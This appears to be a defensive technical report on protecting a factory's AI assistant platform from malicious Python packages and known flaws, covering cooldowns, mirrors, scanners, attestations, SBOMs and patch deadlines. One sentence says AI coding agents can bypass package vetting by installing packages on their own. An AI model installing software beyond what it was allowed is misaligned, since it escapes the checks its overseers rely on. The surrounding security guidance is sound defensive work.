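In uv, the setting for a minimum package age is "exclude-newer", and the value "P3D" means three days. The equivalent in pip is "uploaded-prior-to". Version 26.0 accepted only a fixed date, and version 26.1 added relative periods. PyPI advises setting the minimum age for the whole machine, so that it also covers commands people type by hand. The factory should do this on build servers and developers' laptops as well as on the AI server, since credentials stolen from one machine can give access to another. Renovate chooses versions itself, so it needs its own minimum age.

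Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided all the recent attacks on LiteLLM and agent-framework, because none of their malicious releases stayed on PyPI for much more than two and a half hours. The malicious releases of Telnyx, the phone and messaging package attacked in March, stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. But PyPI's slowest malware case in 2025 took four days to handle, so waiting a week is safer than waiting three days. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which both installers allow.

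A cooldown, which is a delay before installing a new package release, works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. In September, Willison called cooldowns probably the best current defence, but described them as a "hope" that others would spot the attack. If everyone waited a week, the malware might go unnoticed until the week was over.

The evidence on this is mixed. In March, engineers discovered the malicious LiteLLM version because it crashed one of their machines, so they would have found nothing if they had waited. In October, the first report came from researchers at the security company Upwind, according to PyTorchKR, and in November scanning companies flagged both agent-framework releases within minutes. Those companies examine new releases whether or not customers install them. If waiting became widespread, fewer people would therefore find malware by accident,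 but most detection would probably continue.

The final step depends on PyPI's one full-time safety engineer, who works with a few volunteer administrators and outside researchers (Python Developer Tooling Handbook, 2026). To respond faster, PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, and enough of these reports trigger an automatic quarantine. PyPI blocked the Telnyx releases this way, but it still took almost two hours from the first report.

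### An internal mirror of approved packages

An internal mirror is a company's own package index, which its machines use instead of PyPI to install software. A company can run one with the free program devpi or with commercial products such as Artifactory and Nexus Repository. A mirror gives the factory one place to apply its other checks, but it doesn't detect anything by itself.

At the factory, a new release could reach the server like this:

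1. The developer asks for a new version of the model gateway.
2. A separate machine with no useful credentials downloads it from PyPI. It should accept only wheels, because pip may run code from a source distribution even when someone has asked only for a download.
3. Staff scan the files, check their hashes and leave them for the waiting period.
4. If nothing looks wrong, an administrator copies them to the mirror.
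5. The AI server installs from the mirror, and a firewall blocks its access to PyPI.

The setting in the last step is easy to get wrong. In pip, "index-url" replaces PyPI with the mirror, while "extra-index-url" adds the mirror as a second source. With two sources, pip normally installs the highest version it finds in either. This allows an attack known as dependency confusion. Suppose the factory has written its own package, "pump-connector", at version 2. Anyone could publish a "pump-connector" on PyPI at version 99, and the server would install that one instead.

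Many mirrors have no approval step. They fetch whatever a machine requests and keep a copy for later requests. Such a mirror would have fetched the malicious LiteLLM package, and it might have prolonged the exposure by serving its copy after PyPI had blocked the original.

An approved list avoids this but takes work. If a platform uses 300 packages, several might have new releases each day, and a small team would soon start approving them without reading them. The delay before installation and the record of downloads are more realistic benefits. After an attack, staff can use the record to find which machines downloaded the bad version, without starting Python on any of them. They should also test that the waiting period works with the mirror, because pip relies on upload times that some mirrors may not supply.

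### Malware scanning

A malware scanner checks a release for signs of hostile code. Static analysis examines the files without running them, and dynamic analysis installs the package on an isolated machine and monitors what it does. A company can scan packages as they enter its mirror, or use a tool such as SafeDep's free PMG, which checks each package during installation and blocks any it identifies as malicious.

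Static analysis was well suited to detecting the agent-framework attack. According to SafeDep, its scanner found the startup hook, the code that collected credentials and the web address that received them. Each of these can have an innocent use, but together they are very suspicious in a metapackage, which should contain almost no code. Hostile code is harder to recognise in a large package like LiteLLM, because it legitimately reads access keys and contacts outside servers.

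A scanner can block a malicious package only after flagging it. SafeDep flagged version 1.26.1 22 minutes after its release and Endor Labs within three minutes, so neither product might have stopped a build job that installed it after two minutes. Combining a scanner with a waiting period solves this problem because the scanner then has days to finish.

PyPI says it has flagged new projects whose names look like typosquats since 2025. This check does not protect against a malicious release of a genuine project.

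### How often scanners are wrong

A scanner can miss malware or flag a harmless package by mistake. Because almost all packages are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

In *Bad Snakes*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2023) tested three free tools for detecting malware in Python packages, including checks that PyPI had tried. The tools wrongly flagged between 15% and 97% of the harmless packages. Stricter rules for what counted as suspicious reduced the false alarms, but the tools then missed too much malware to be useful. PyPI's administrators told the researchers that even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be too high.

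PyPI's size explains the demand for a low false-alarm rate. It received about 10,700 new files a day in 2025. If 15% of them set off a false alarm, its staff would have to check about 1,600 files a day, and even a 0.1% rate would leave them about 11.

The factory scans far fewer files, so it can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate. Suppose its 300 packages have 600 new releases a year and its scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. That gives six false alarms a year, which is manageable. But if each package has a 0.0005 chance of a malicious release each year, as assumed earlier, the factory would expect only 0.15 malicious releases a year. Even if the scanner caught every one, there would be 40 false alarms for each real one. After several years of correctly dismissing alarms, staff could mistakenly dismiss a real one.

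The tools in *Bad Snakes* are several years old, and today's commercial scanners are probably much better. It is hard to say how much better, because most of the recent detection data comes from companies that sell scanners. SafeDep's scanner gave the two agent-framework releases "malicious" scores of 0.98 and 0.99, but these scores don't show how often the scanner is correct. A company that announces within minutes that it caught an attack has no similar reason to report the attacks it missed or the harmless packages it flagged.

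The factory could get a better estimate of a scanner's false-alarm rate by counting the alarms it raises on last year's releases of the factory's own packages, since nearly all of these should be harmless. This test would do little to show how much malware the scanner misses.

### How attestations work

A scanner examines what a release contains, while an attestation is a signed statement of where it came from.

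Most attestations on PyPI depend on Trusted Publishing and its short-lived tokens. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes the signing process, which uses Sigstore, a free public signing service:

1. The build service, such as GitHub Actions, issues the job a digital identity token naming its repository and workflow (the file of instructions for the job).
2. The job creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. It sends the public key and the identity token to Sigstore.
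3. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate tying the public key to that job's identity.
4. The job signs the release with the private key and then throws the key away.
5. Sigstore records the certificate and the signature in public logs, which anyone can inspect.

Because the private key exists only briefly, an attacker has no permanent signing key to steal. The signature covers the file's hash, so verifying the attestation also reveals any change made after signing, for example on an internal mirror.

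Users can check an attestation with the pypi-attestations tool. The developers of ONNX, a format for exchanging AI models, publish an example in which the user enters the file's name and the address of the repository it should have come from, and the tool checks whether the two match. The user has to know the right address beforehand, because an attacker can produce a valid attestation from their own repository.

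A lock file can make vetting easier. Cannon's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that Python's standard lock file format, pylock.toml, can record each package's publisher, including the repository and workflow. A program can compare this record with what PyPI lists. A person reviewing an update might also notice that the publisher has changed or that the attestation has disappeared.

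Automatic checks during installation are less developed. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* warns that the commands for these checks are likely to change. For now, the factory would need to write a small script or check its most important packages by hand.

### How many packages have them

When PyPI launched attestations in November 2024, 20 of the 360 most popular packages had them, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. In 2025, 17% of all uploads included one, and more than 20% came through Trusted Publishing. The 2024 figure counts popular packages and the 2025 figures count uploads, so they don't show exactly how fast adoption grew.

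By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects, or about 7% of those on PyPI, used Trusted Publishing. Trusted Publishing accounts for a larger share of uploads, probably because many of the other projects are inactive. If the factory's packages matched the 17% average, about 50 of its 300 would have attestations. Requiring an attestation for every package would block most of the platform's packages, including the genuine agent-framework.

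A more practical rule is to record which packages have an attestation today and investigate if a package loses its attestation or comes from a new publisher. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook also says that a missing attestation is most informative when the package used to have one.

### What attestations would have shown in the 2026 attacks

An attestation check would not have distinguished the malicious LiteLLM releases in March from earlier legitimate ones. The attackers uploaded the malicious releases with a stolen token before LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, so the earlier releases had no attestations either. If LiteLLM had been using attestations for months, their sudden absence would have been a strong warning. Cannon makes this argument about a similar direct upload.

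The agent-framework attack had the same problem. The malicious releases had no attestation, but neither did Microsoft's genuine version 1.26.0, so the lack of one did not show that a release was malicious.

The attestation check would most likely have passed in October. The attacker made LiteLLM's release repository fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm", and the official pipeline then built and published the result. An ordinary attestation names the pipeline that published a file, and that pipeline had not changed. Cornelißen reports that this is why the signature and origin looked correct. The conclusion that the check would have passed is inferred from how the attack worked, and the attestation itself would be better evidence.

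SLSA provenance, a more detailed kind of attestation that PyPI also accepts, might have helped because it can record where the source code originally came from. If LiteLLM's pipeline had recorded the repository it fetched the code from, the attestation would have included the lookalike name. But these attestations often name only the repository that runs the build, and a reviewer would still have had to notice one extra hyphen.

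In *You shouldn't trust trusted publishing*, Woodruff, who worked on the system, warns against reading too much into its name and describes it as "just a form of authentication". The "trust" is between PyPI and a build service, and PyPI deliberately shows no green tick that users might mistake for a safety rating.

Attestations can still help after an attack. In late 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images. Martin-Jones explains in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that the project's attestations let investigators trace the malicious activity during and after the incident. A factory that used the package to find defects on a production line would have learned sooner which releases to distrust, but the attestations would not have stopped it from installing them.

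### Comparing a release with its source code

Comparing the published files with the public source code before installation would have exposed all three attacks. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, draws this lesson from the March attack. The method is to unpack the release, hash each file, and look for files that differ from the official repository or don't exist there.

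Comparisons between a package and its source repository are untidy in practice, as Singh found with LiteLLM 1.107.0. The source distribution did not match the code labelled 1.107.0 on GitHub. It matched a version from almost two hours later, apart from five edited files. Four had the same harmless line added, which also appears in genuine releases. The fifth contained the line that made the build tool include the attacker's folder.

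The attack was much easier to spot in the wheels, because all seven contained three files, including both startup hooks, that were not in LiteLLM's public source. A factory that compared only the source distribution with the public source would have had to notice one suspicious line, so it should compare the wheel it installs.

File comparison also cannot verify compiled code, which LiteLLM now includes. The compiled file in a wheel never matches a source file, because a build tool has turned the source into machine code. If the attacker had hidden the stealer there, the comparison would have missed it. Checking compiled code requires rebuilding it from the official source and seeing whether the result is identical, which works only if the project has made its builds repeatable.

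The comparison also misses code that an attacker has added to the official source. Comparing 300 packages takes too long, but the factory could reasonably do it for the gateway and the connector, which hold the most valuable credentials. For the rest, a simple script could report any new .pth file or sitecustomize.py, since few packages need them.

### Choosing fewer packages

Each package the factory removes is one fewer that an attacker can use. The command "uv tree" shows which other packages each direct dependency brings in. A developer can often install a framework's core and the few connectors the assistant needs, instead of the metapackage or an extra called "all".

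The attacker published malicious versions only of the agent-framework metapackage, so developers who had installed just agent-framework-core, which holds the framework's code, would not have received the stealer.

When attackers compromised the mistralai package in May, LiteLLM was unaffected because its gateway sends web requests directly to Mistral's service and never installs that package. However, LiteLLM's developers have to write and maintain the code for these requests themselves, and may make mistakes that Mistral's developers would not.

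The factory might not need a model gateway either, if it uses only one model provider. Removing the gateway would also remove a database of keys and request logs. The orchestration framework would then need the provider's real key instead of a virtual one, so a break-in there would do more damage. This seems worthwhile for a single assistant, but a company with 20 applications would have to store its real keys in 20 places.

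AI coding agents can bypass this vetting by installing packages on their own. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* recommends making them get approval first, partly because they may install a package whose name a model has invented.

### Judging how well a project is maintained

Before adding a package, the developer can check when its last release came out, how many people can publish it and how quickly its maintainers fixed the last security flaw. PyPI lets owners mark a project as archived, which means they no longer maintain it. Automated tools such as OpenSSF Scorecard rate some maintenance and security practices, including whether someone reviews code changes.

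These checks predict slow repairs better than they predict takeovers. LiteLLM and agent-framework were active and widely used, so they would probably have passed in the weeks before they were attacked. Their popularity also made them attractive targets. LiteLLM had strict rules for approving changes in October, but the attacker switched them off.

Frequent releases don't necessarily mean that a project fixes security flaws quickly. Chroma published nine new versions while HiddenLayer was waiting for a reply about Chroma's most serious flaw. A developer vetting a package would learn more by checking how long its maintainers took to answer a few past security reports.

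A sudden change in who can publish a package also deserves attention. PyPI lists each project's maintainers, and agent-framework's list included an account created on the day of the attack. Factory staff would not have been checking that page at the time, but a script on the mirror could hold back any release that follows a change of maintainers.

### How the controls compare

The table assumes that the factory had each control in place before the attack and would otherwise have installed the newest version. A control "stops" an attack if it would have kept the malicious package off the server without a lucky decision by someone at the factory.

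| Control | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes, not updated during the attack | Stops: the server keeps an older version | Stops: same reason, but Docker images need a digest | Stops: also fixes the packages that the metapackage installs |
| Waiting period of a week | Stops: PyPI blocked the releases within 3 hours | Stops: PyPI blocked the release within 2 hours, but the setting does not cover Docker images | Stops: PyPI blocked both releases within 41 minutes of the first upload |
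| Mirror with an approved list | May stop: depends on how quickly staff approve updates | May stop: same reason, and images need a mirror too | May stop: same reason |
| Malware scanning | May stop: the scanner has to recognise the code before installation | May stop: same reason | May stop: the first warnings took 3 to 22 minutes |
| Watching for a lost or changed attestation | Does not stop: LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing | Does not stop: the official pipeline published the release | Does not stop: the genuine version had no attestation |
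| Comparing the wheel with the source | May stop: the hostile code was not in the public source, but someone has to check | May stop: three extra files stand out, but someone has to check | May stop: the public source had no matching release, but someone has to check |
| Fewer packages | May stop: helps if LiteLLM was only a dependency | May stop: same reason | May stop: the core package was unaffected |
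| Judging maintenance | Does not stop: the project was active and popular | May stop: the March attack might have persuaded a customer to leave | Does not stop: it was Microsoft's official package |

The two controls that stop all three attacks are among the easiest to set up. A lock file takes one command to create, and a waiting period takes one line of settings. The factory should start with those, request its Docker images by digest, and spend its limited review time on the gateway and the connector.

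All three attacks were discovered within hours, which favours waiting before installing. If an attacker's code did nothing suspicious for a month, the factory would need the scanner or the comparison with the source to find it, or would have to rely on the server's isolation from the plant.

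## Finding and patching known flaws

A lock file and a waiting period keep new malicious releases off the factory's server, but they also leave old versions in place, including versions with publicly known flaws. The factory needs a routine for patching those flaws and a way to exempt urgent patches from the waiting period.

Suppose the developer had built the maintenance assistant in Langflow. On 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC, Langflow's developers published their advisory on CVE-2026-33017, which lets a visitor run code on the server. The first recorded attack came about 20 hours later. The factory's staff would have had to:

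1. learn that the flaw exists
2. find every machine that runs an affected version
3. decide how urgent the repair is
4. test the repaired version
5. install it
6. confirm that the repaired version is running and that nobody broke in beforehand.

### Learning of the flaw

Public databases such as OSV collect advisories in a form that programs can search, and tools like pip-audit check a server's Python packages against such a database. If the factory had run this check nightly at 02:00 UTC, it could have received a warning six hours after the Langflow advisory, provided the database already had the entry. A weekly check would have found the flaw three and a half days late on average.

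Staff cannot find all the known flaws by reading advisories, because there are too many. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI-assisted research with finding most of them.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that became known as exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that time. At the same rate, 100,000 flaws would mean about 1,400 exploited ones. (The 495 include older flaws, so the 1.4% is a ratio between two counts and does not follow one group of flaws over time.)

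The daily number of new flaws also grew during the year. Garrity's figures imply about 35,000 new flaws from January to June, or roughly 200 a day. If Loupia's total uses the same method, the rate from July to mid-November was about 470 a day.

### Finding where the component runs

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. If the factory has one for each system, its staff can search for "langflow" once instead of logging in to every server. SBOMs matter even more for products the factory buys, such as the historian, because customers usually have no other practical way to learn which components they contain.

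CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what eighteen government organisations agreed an SBOM should contain. It should list each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifiers and hash, show which other component includes it, and cover transitive dependencies. It should also mark any missing information as either unknown or withheld. If a new flaw is found in a component that is not on a product's SBOM, a customer should then be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect that product.

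A software bill of materials (SBOM) can leave out a vulnerable library without marking anything as unknown, because common scanners miss compiled libraries that publishers copy into Python wheels. CISA therefore wants the SBOM to record which tool made it. It also wants the SBOM to record the stage at which the tool ran, since a list made from source code can differ from one made from the finished program.

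A software bill of materials (SBOM) does not normally show how a program is being run. It might list Chroma 1.5.9, for example, without showing whether the factory runs the vulnerable Python server or the unaffected Rust one. The factory has to record separately which server it started, on which machine, and what that machine can connect to.

### The G7's minimum elements for AI systems

An ordinary SBOM does not describe some parts of AI systems, such as models and training data. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 elements to add, arranged in seven clusters. The working group brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies and works with the European Commission.

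| Cluster | Elements | What the factory's SBOM might record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The gateway, framework and database, and how data flows between them |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer and hash of the embedding model and the language model |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Origin, content and sensitivity of the training data |
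| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries and runtime environments, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Access controls, and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of robustness tests, and uptime |

The most useful addition for patching is probably the description of data flows. If a factory has five AI applications and a flaw appears in a library they all use, this entry shows which one connects to the historian.

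The hash of the embedding model helps the factory notice if someone has replaced the model. A hash cannot do this for a language model that an outside provider runs, because the factory never receives the file. Under the guidance, authors should mark the hash as unknown in such cases, so the entry for the language model, the most capable part of the assistant, may contain the least information.

The working group considered a separate element for an AI system's degree of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a break-in could do, but decided against it. The omission matters for plants, which need to know whether an assistant can change equipment settings, but they can add the entry themselves.

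The working group also accepts that an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" alone and must be linked to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. An analyst quoted in CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) says an SBOM gives buyers only the vendor's claims about what is in the system. The factory could check a supplier's SBOM against a scan of the delivered product.

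### Deciding how urgent the repair is

A scan of 300 packages may report dozens of flaws. Several kinds of information can help a small team choose where to start.

A published CVSS score usually does not reflect whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Ranking flaws by CVSS alone therefore puts a severe flaw that attackers ignore above a milder one that they use every day.

A flaw's entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is a strong reason to act, but flaws missing from the catalogue may also be under attack. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of the newly exploited flaws on its decoy servers, and Garrity found only 12 of them in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck's larger catalogue included 28 exploited flaws in AI products.

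Exploit-prediction scores are meant to give earlier warning. The best known is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days, and the estimate is updated daily. It cannot account for whether attackers could reach the factory's server, and on the day of an advisory it is based on little evidence. EPSS is probably more useful for sorting a backlog of old flaws than for assessing a flaw like Langflow's.

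Suppliers can also state that a flaw does not affect their product, even though the product contains the faulty component. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a machine-readable format for reporting a product's status as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status can spare the factory an unnecessary shutdown. But suppliers can be wrong about which code runs, and analysis tools often get this wrong for Python, so the status is more convincing if the supplier gives a specific reason for it.

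CISA's *BOD 26-04* (June 2026), a directive to US civilian government agencies, sets deadlines based on some of this information. The deadlines depend on whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or partial control. CISA publishes the last three for every CVE. The table rearranges the 16 combinations reproduced in Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

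| In CISA's catalogue | Can be automated | Control gained | Exposed machine | Internal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, and look for a break-in | 3 days, and look for a break-in |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, and look for a break-in | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
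| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next upgrade |

CISA's ratings can lead to a very different patching order from CVSS scores. LangChain's flaw CVE-2025-68664 scores as high as 9.3 on CVSS, but an attacker has to study each application before exploiting it and mainly obtains secrets. If CISA rates the flaw as giving only partial control through an attack that cannot be automated, patching an internal server can wait until its next upgrade.

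The deadlines can allow more time than attackers need, as Langflow's flaw shows. If CISA rates the flaw as automatable with total control, an exposed server would have had three days from 17 March, but the first recorded attack came in less than a day. An internal server would have had 60 days from 17 March, shortened to three days on 25 March, when CISA added the flaw to its catalogue.

The questions also leave out what the vulnerable machine is connected to. Netzer suggests adding the importance of the affected system, as an older CISA method does. The factory could do this by treating its AI server as exposed, because the server holds the historian's certificate. That would give the Langflow flaw a three-day deadline from the first day and the LangChain flaw a 60-day deadline.

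The directive binds only federal agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval programme for cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. According to AFCEA, a defence and security association, CISA has also strongly encouraged critical infrastructure operators to adopt the approach.

### Whether to wait or patch

A security fix is a new release, so the factory's waiting period applies to it too. *Dependency cooldown considered harmful* describes the resulting deadlock. When a package's developers disclose a flaw and release its fix on the same day, pip-audit fails the build because the old version is vulnerable, and uv won't install the new version because it is too recent.

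The times from recent incidents show how much room there is between the two dangers.

| Event | Time after publication |
|---|---|
| PyPI blocks agent-framework 1.26.2 | 8 minutes |
| PyPI blocks agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes |
| PyPI blocks LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| PyPI blocks the March LiteLLM releases | About 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Researchers find malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package | About 3 hours |
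| PyPI blocks the malicious Telnyx releases | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Attackers first use the Langflow flaw | About 20 hours |
| PyPI finishes its slowest malware case of 2025 | 4 days |
| Half of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count have come under attack | 80 days |

The Axios figure comes from Datadog Security Labs, and the 80-day figure from Garrity. A delay of 12 hours falls between the Telnyx and Langflow cases, but that window is narrow and based on a few incidents. No delay can help with the 23% of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication.

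As a rough rule, a factory should wait to install a new release if the release is more likely to be malicious than an attacker is to break in through the old version's flaw during the wait. This assumes that both would do the same damage and that other people would find the malware within the waiting period.

If there is one malicious release per 2,000 packages a year and each package has two releases a year, as assumed earlier, then *m* = 0.00025. A routine update repairs no known flaw, so *e* is close to zero and the factory should wait.

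For a security fix, Garrity found that attackers used about 200 of the flaws within 31 days of publication. Out of about 35,000, that is a chance of roughly 0.006. The attackers also have to reach this particular server. If the chance of that is *r*, then

*e* = 0.006 × *r*

and *e* is larger than *m* when *r* is above about 0.04. A server open to the internet is well above 4%, so it should get the fix at once. An internal server may be below it, in which case a week's wait does little harm. Once attackers are known to be using the flaw, the 0.006 becomes 1 and the threshold for *r* falls to 0.025%, which few servers could be confident of meeting.

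The calculation is crude because *m* is an assumption and the 0.006 covers all kinds of software, including website systems, which had a third of the newly exploited flaws. Using a 31-day figure for a one-week wait also makes patching look somewhat more urgent than it is. Still, the difference between routine updates and fixes for exploited flaws is so large that better numbers probably wouldn't reverse it.

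This suggests the following rule for the factory:

- Routine updates wait seven days.
- A version that an independent advisory names as the fix for a flaw waits 12 hours, while staff check and test it.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, staff close off the vulnerable function immediately and install the fix as soon as it passes the checks.

Seven days is a common waiting period before adopting a new software release. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them had tried a waiting period, and about 64% of the general delays they set were seven days.

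Dependabot now has a three-day wait by default, and security updates skip it, according to InfoQ (2026).

A waiting period should not replace routine updates, because they often contain the fix before anyone announces the flaw. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security releases. The median was 111 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot, 73 days for those with evidence of its security updates (which start only after an advisory), and 10 days for those that had configured routine version updates. The last group may be better maintained, but the ranking is plausible because most of the delay occurred before any tool proposed the update.

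### A malicious release that poses as a fix

Exempting security fixes from the seven-day wait gives attackers a reason to disguise malware as a security fix. If the factory trusted the release notes, an attacker could skip the wait just by writing "fixes critical vulnerability" in them. The exemption therefore requires an advisory from someone other than the uploader.

A more careful attacker could steal a publishing token and wait for a real flaw. Suppose the gateway's developers publish an advisory at noon that names version 1.5.1 as the fix. At 14:00 the attacker uploads version 1.5.2 and describes it as a more complete repair. Version 1.5.2 is not named in the advisory, so under the rule it has to wait seven days.

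An exception to the wait works only if it covers one exact version. If staff exempt the whole package, the installer will pick 1.5.2 because it is newer. In uv, they can avoid this by giving the package its own cut-off time just after the genuine fix came out, then recording the fix's hash in the lock file.

An attacker who controls the project, as in LiteLLM's October attack, might publish a false advisory along with a malicious release. Databases that review advisories before listing them could catch it, but they might accept a convincing one. The 12-hour hold would then be the main protection. It would have been long enough in October, but not against malware that nobody noticed for a day.

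GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that waiting does little against dormant backdoors or a compromised build system. LiteLLM's build system was compromised in October, but a short wait would still have worked because the malware was conspicuous. For the gateway and the connector, staff should use the 12-hour wait to compare the new wheel with the public source code.

### Testing, installing and confirming

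The factory can test the fix on a copy of the assistant that has no historian certificate. Staff might ask it 20 saved questions and check that it still finds the right manual pages and reads sample data correctly. They should also check the lock file for changes to other packages, since an urgent fix is a bad time to bring in 30 unrelated updates.

Before installing the fix, staff should save the server's logs, especially if the assistant runs in a container, because replacing the container can delete them. In certain cases, CISA (2026) requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before the patch. A patch closes the flaw but does not remove a backdoor or cancel stolen keys. For Langflow, staff would look for unexpected requests to the vulnerable endpoint and unexplained outgoing connections.

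After staff install the new package, a running Python program keeps the old code in memory until someone restarts it, and a container keeps using its old image until someone replaces it. Staff should therefore check the version the running program reports instead of relying on the list of installed packages. They should also scan again later, because a fix can be incomplete, as Langflow's was.

### Why plants patch slowly

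Staff can restart the AI server in a few minutes, and at worst engineers have to look things up themselves while it is down. Updating a historian, an operator station or a controller can interrupt production, so that work goes more slowly.

Many plants run continuously and allow changes only in planned maintenance windows. Stopping a furnace or a chemical reactor for an update could cost far more than the update is worth, and restarting it may take days.

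The equipment's supplier has to approve a patch before the customer installs it. Suppliers test operating-system and library updates with their own products, and a customer who installs an update before it is approved may lose support or find that the operator screens no longer work.

The plant then has to test the change itself. If the system is connected to a safety function, engineers may have to show that an emergency shutdown still works, which they often cannot do while the process is running.

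If a supplier takes 30 days to approve a patch and testing takes another 14, a plant with two planned shutdowns a year would then wait an average of 91 days to install it. Together, these delays would average 135 days, and they would reach 226 days if the patch just missed a shutdown. Half of the exploited flaws in Garrity's count had come under attack within 80 days.

Vendors leave some known flaws unpatched. Siemens took more than seven months to tell customers that it did not plan to fix the OpenSSL flaw in its AI inference server.

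Slow patching also occurs outside plants. The Java projects without Dependabot took 111 days. Plants have better reasons to delay, such as having to restart a furnace, and CISA's table partly allows for this by letting internal machines wait for the next upgrade if attackers are not using the flaw and cannot automate the attack.

### What to do until the repair is possible

During the four weeks between Langflow's advisory and its first safe version, the factory could have chosen from several temporary measures.

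| Measure | Example | Cost while it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Block the vulnerable address or port | Refuse all requests to Langflow's public build endpoint | People without an account cannot use public flows |
| Filter requests | Block requests that resemble the published attack | Attackers may find a variant that gets through |
| Take away valuable credentials | Remove the historian's certificate from the AI server | The assistant can search manuals but not read sensor data |
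| Stop the program | Shut down the assistant | Engineers look up manuals and readings themselves |

Blocking the endpoint would have been the best choice for the factory, because its engineers have accounts and would hardly notice. Filtering is weaker because it depends on recognising hostile requests, but it is more useful when people need the vulnerable function.

Removing the certificate limits what an attacker gains from a break-in, though it does not prevent one. Staff should revoke the certificate at the historian as well as delete the file, in case someone has already copied it.

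The same measures work for plant equipment, but they may have to last until the next shutdown. If the supplier plans no fix, they may have to last until someone replaces the product. For example, a plant could block a controller's web page at the firewall without touching the controller. Each measure needs a named owner and a review date. Otherwise, someone may remove a firewall rule months later without knowing it was the only protection for an unpatched machine.

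Staff should test the measure from another machine and review it if the flaw appears in CISA's catalogue. On 25 March, a factory that had only filtered requests would have had good reason to block the endpoint completely.

### What EU law requires of suppliers

A factory depends on its suppliers to find flaws, announce them and publish fixes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to do this. As adopted, the regulation applies in stages.

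The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it. These duties cover products that were already on the market.

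Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then be barred from selling products with known exploitable flaws, and will have to check the third-party components they use and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

Manufacturers will also have to prepare an SBOM. CISA notes that it is part of a product's technical documentation, which is mainly for the authorities, and the law does not require manufacturers to give it to customers. The SBOM has to cover only top-level dependencies. For a platform like the factory's, that could mean listing only four of 300 packages, so the factory should ask for a complete SBOM in its purchase contracts.

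The law does not cover volunteers who publish a package without any commercial activity, so the company that sells a product containing the package is responsible for checking it. It also does not cover an assistant that the factory builds only for its own use, because the assistant is not a product on the market. The factory has to maintain it without a manufacturer's support.

Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the law's security update requirements unless the manufacturer substantially changes them later. Industrial equipment often stays in use for decades, so many plants will still have exempt machines long after the law fully applies.

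## Limiting what a compromised AI platform can reach

A factory that runs hundreds of third-party software packages should expect an attacker to get in through one of them eventually. Its engineers can therefore plan for an attacker who already runs code on the AI server and work out what that attacker could reach.

In the original design, the attacker could reach the historian because the server had a certificate for it and a standing connection through the industrial DMZ, but the redesigned assistant has neither.

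### Sending readings out of the plant

In the new design, once a minute, a small program next to the historian reads the values the assistant needs and sends them to a database on the business network. The assistant's connector queries this copy, so the AI server holds no historian login that an attacker could steal. The firewall lets the program open connections out of the plant network but blocks connections in the other direction, so the AI server cannot contact the historian.

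CISA and ASD's ACSC call this a push-based architecture. They also accept a brokered one, in which an intermediate server passes on only selected values or summaries.

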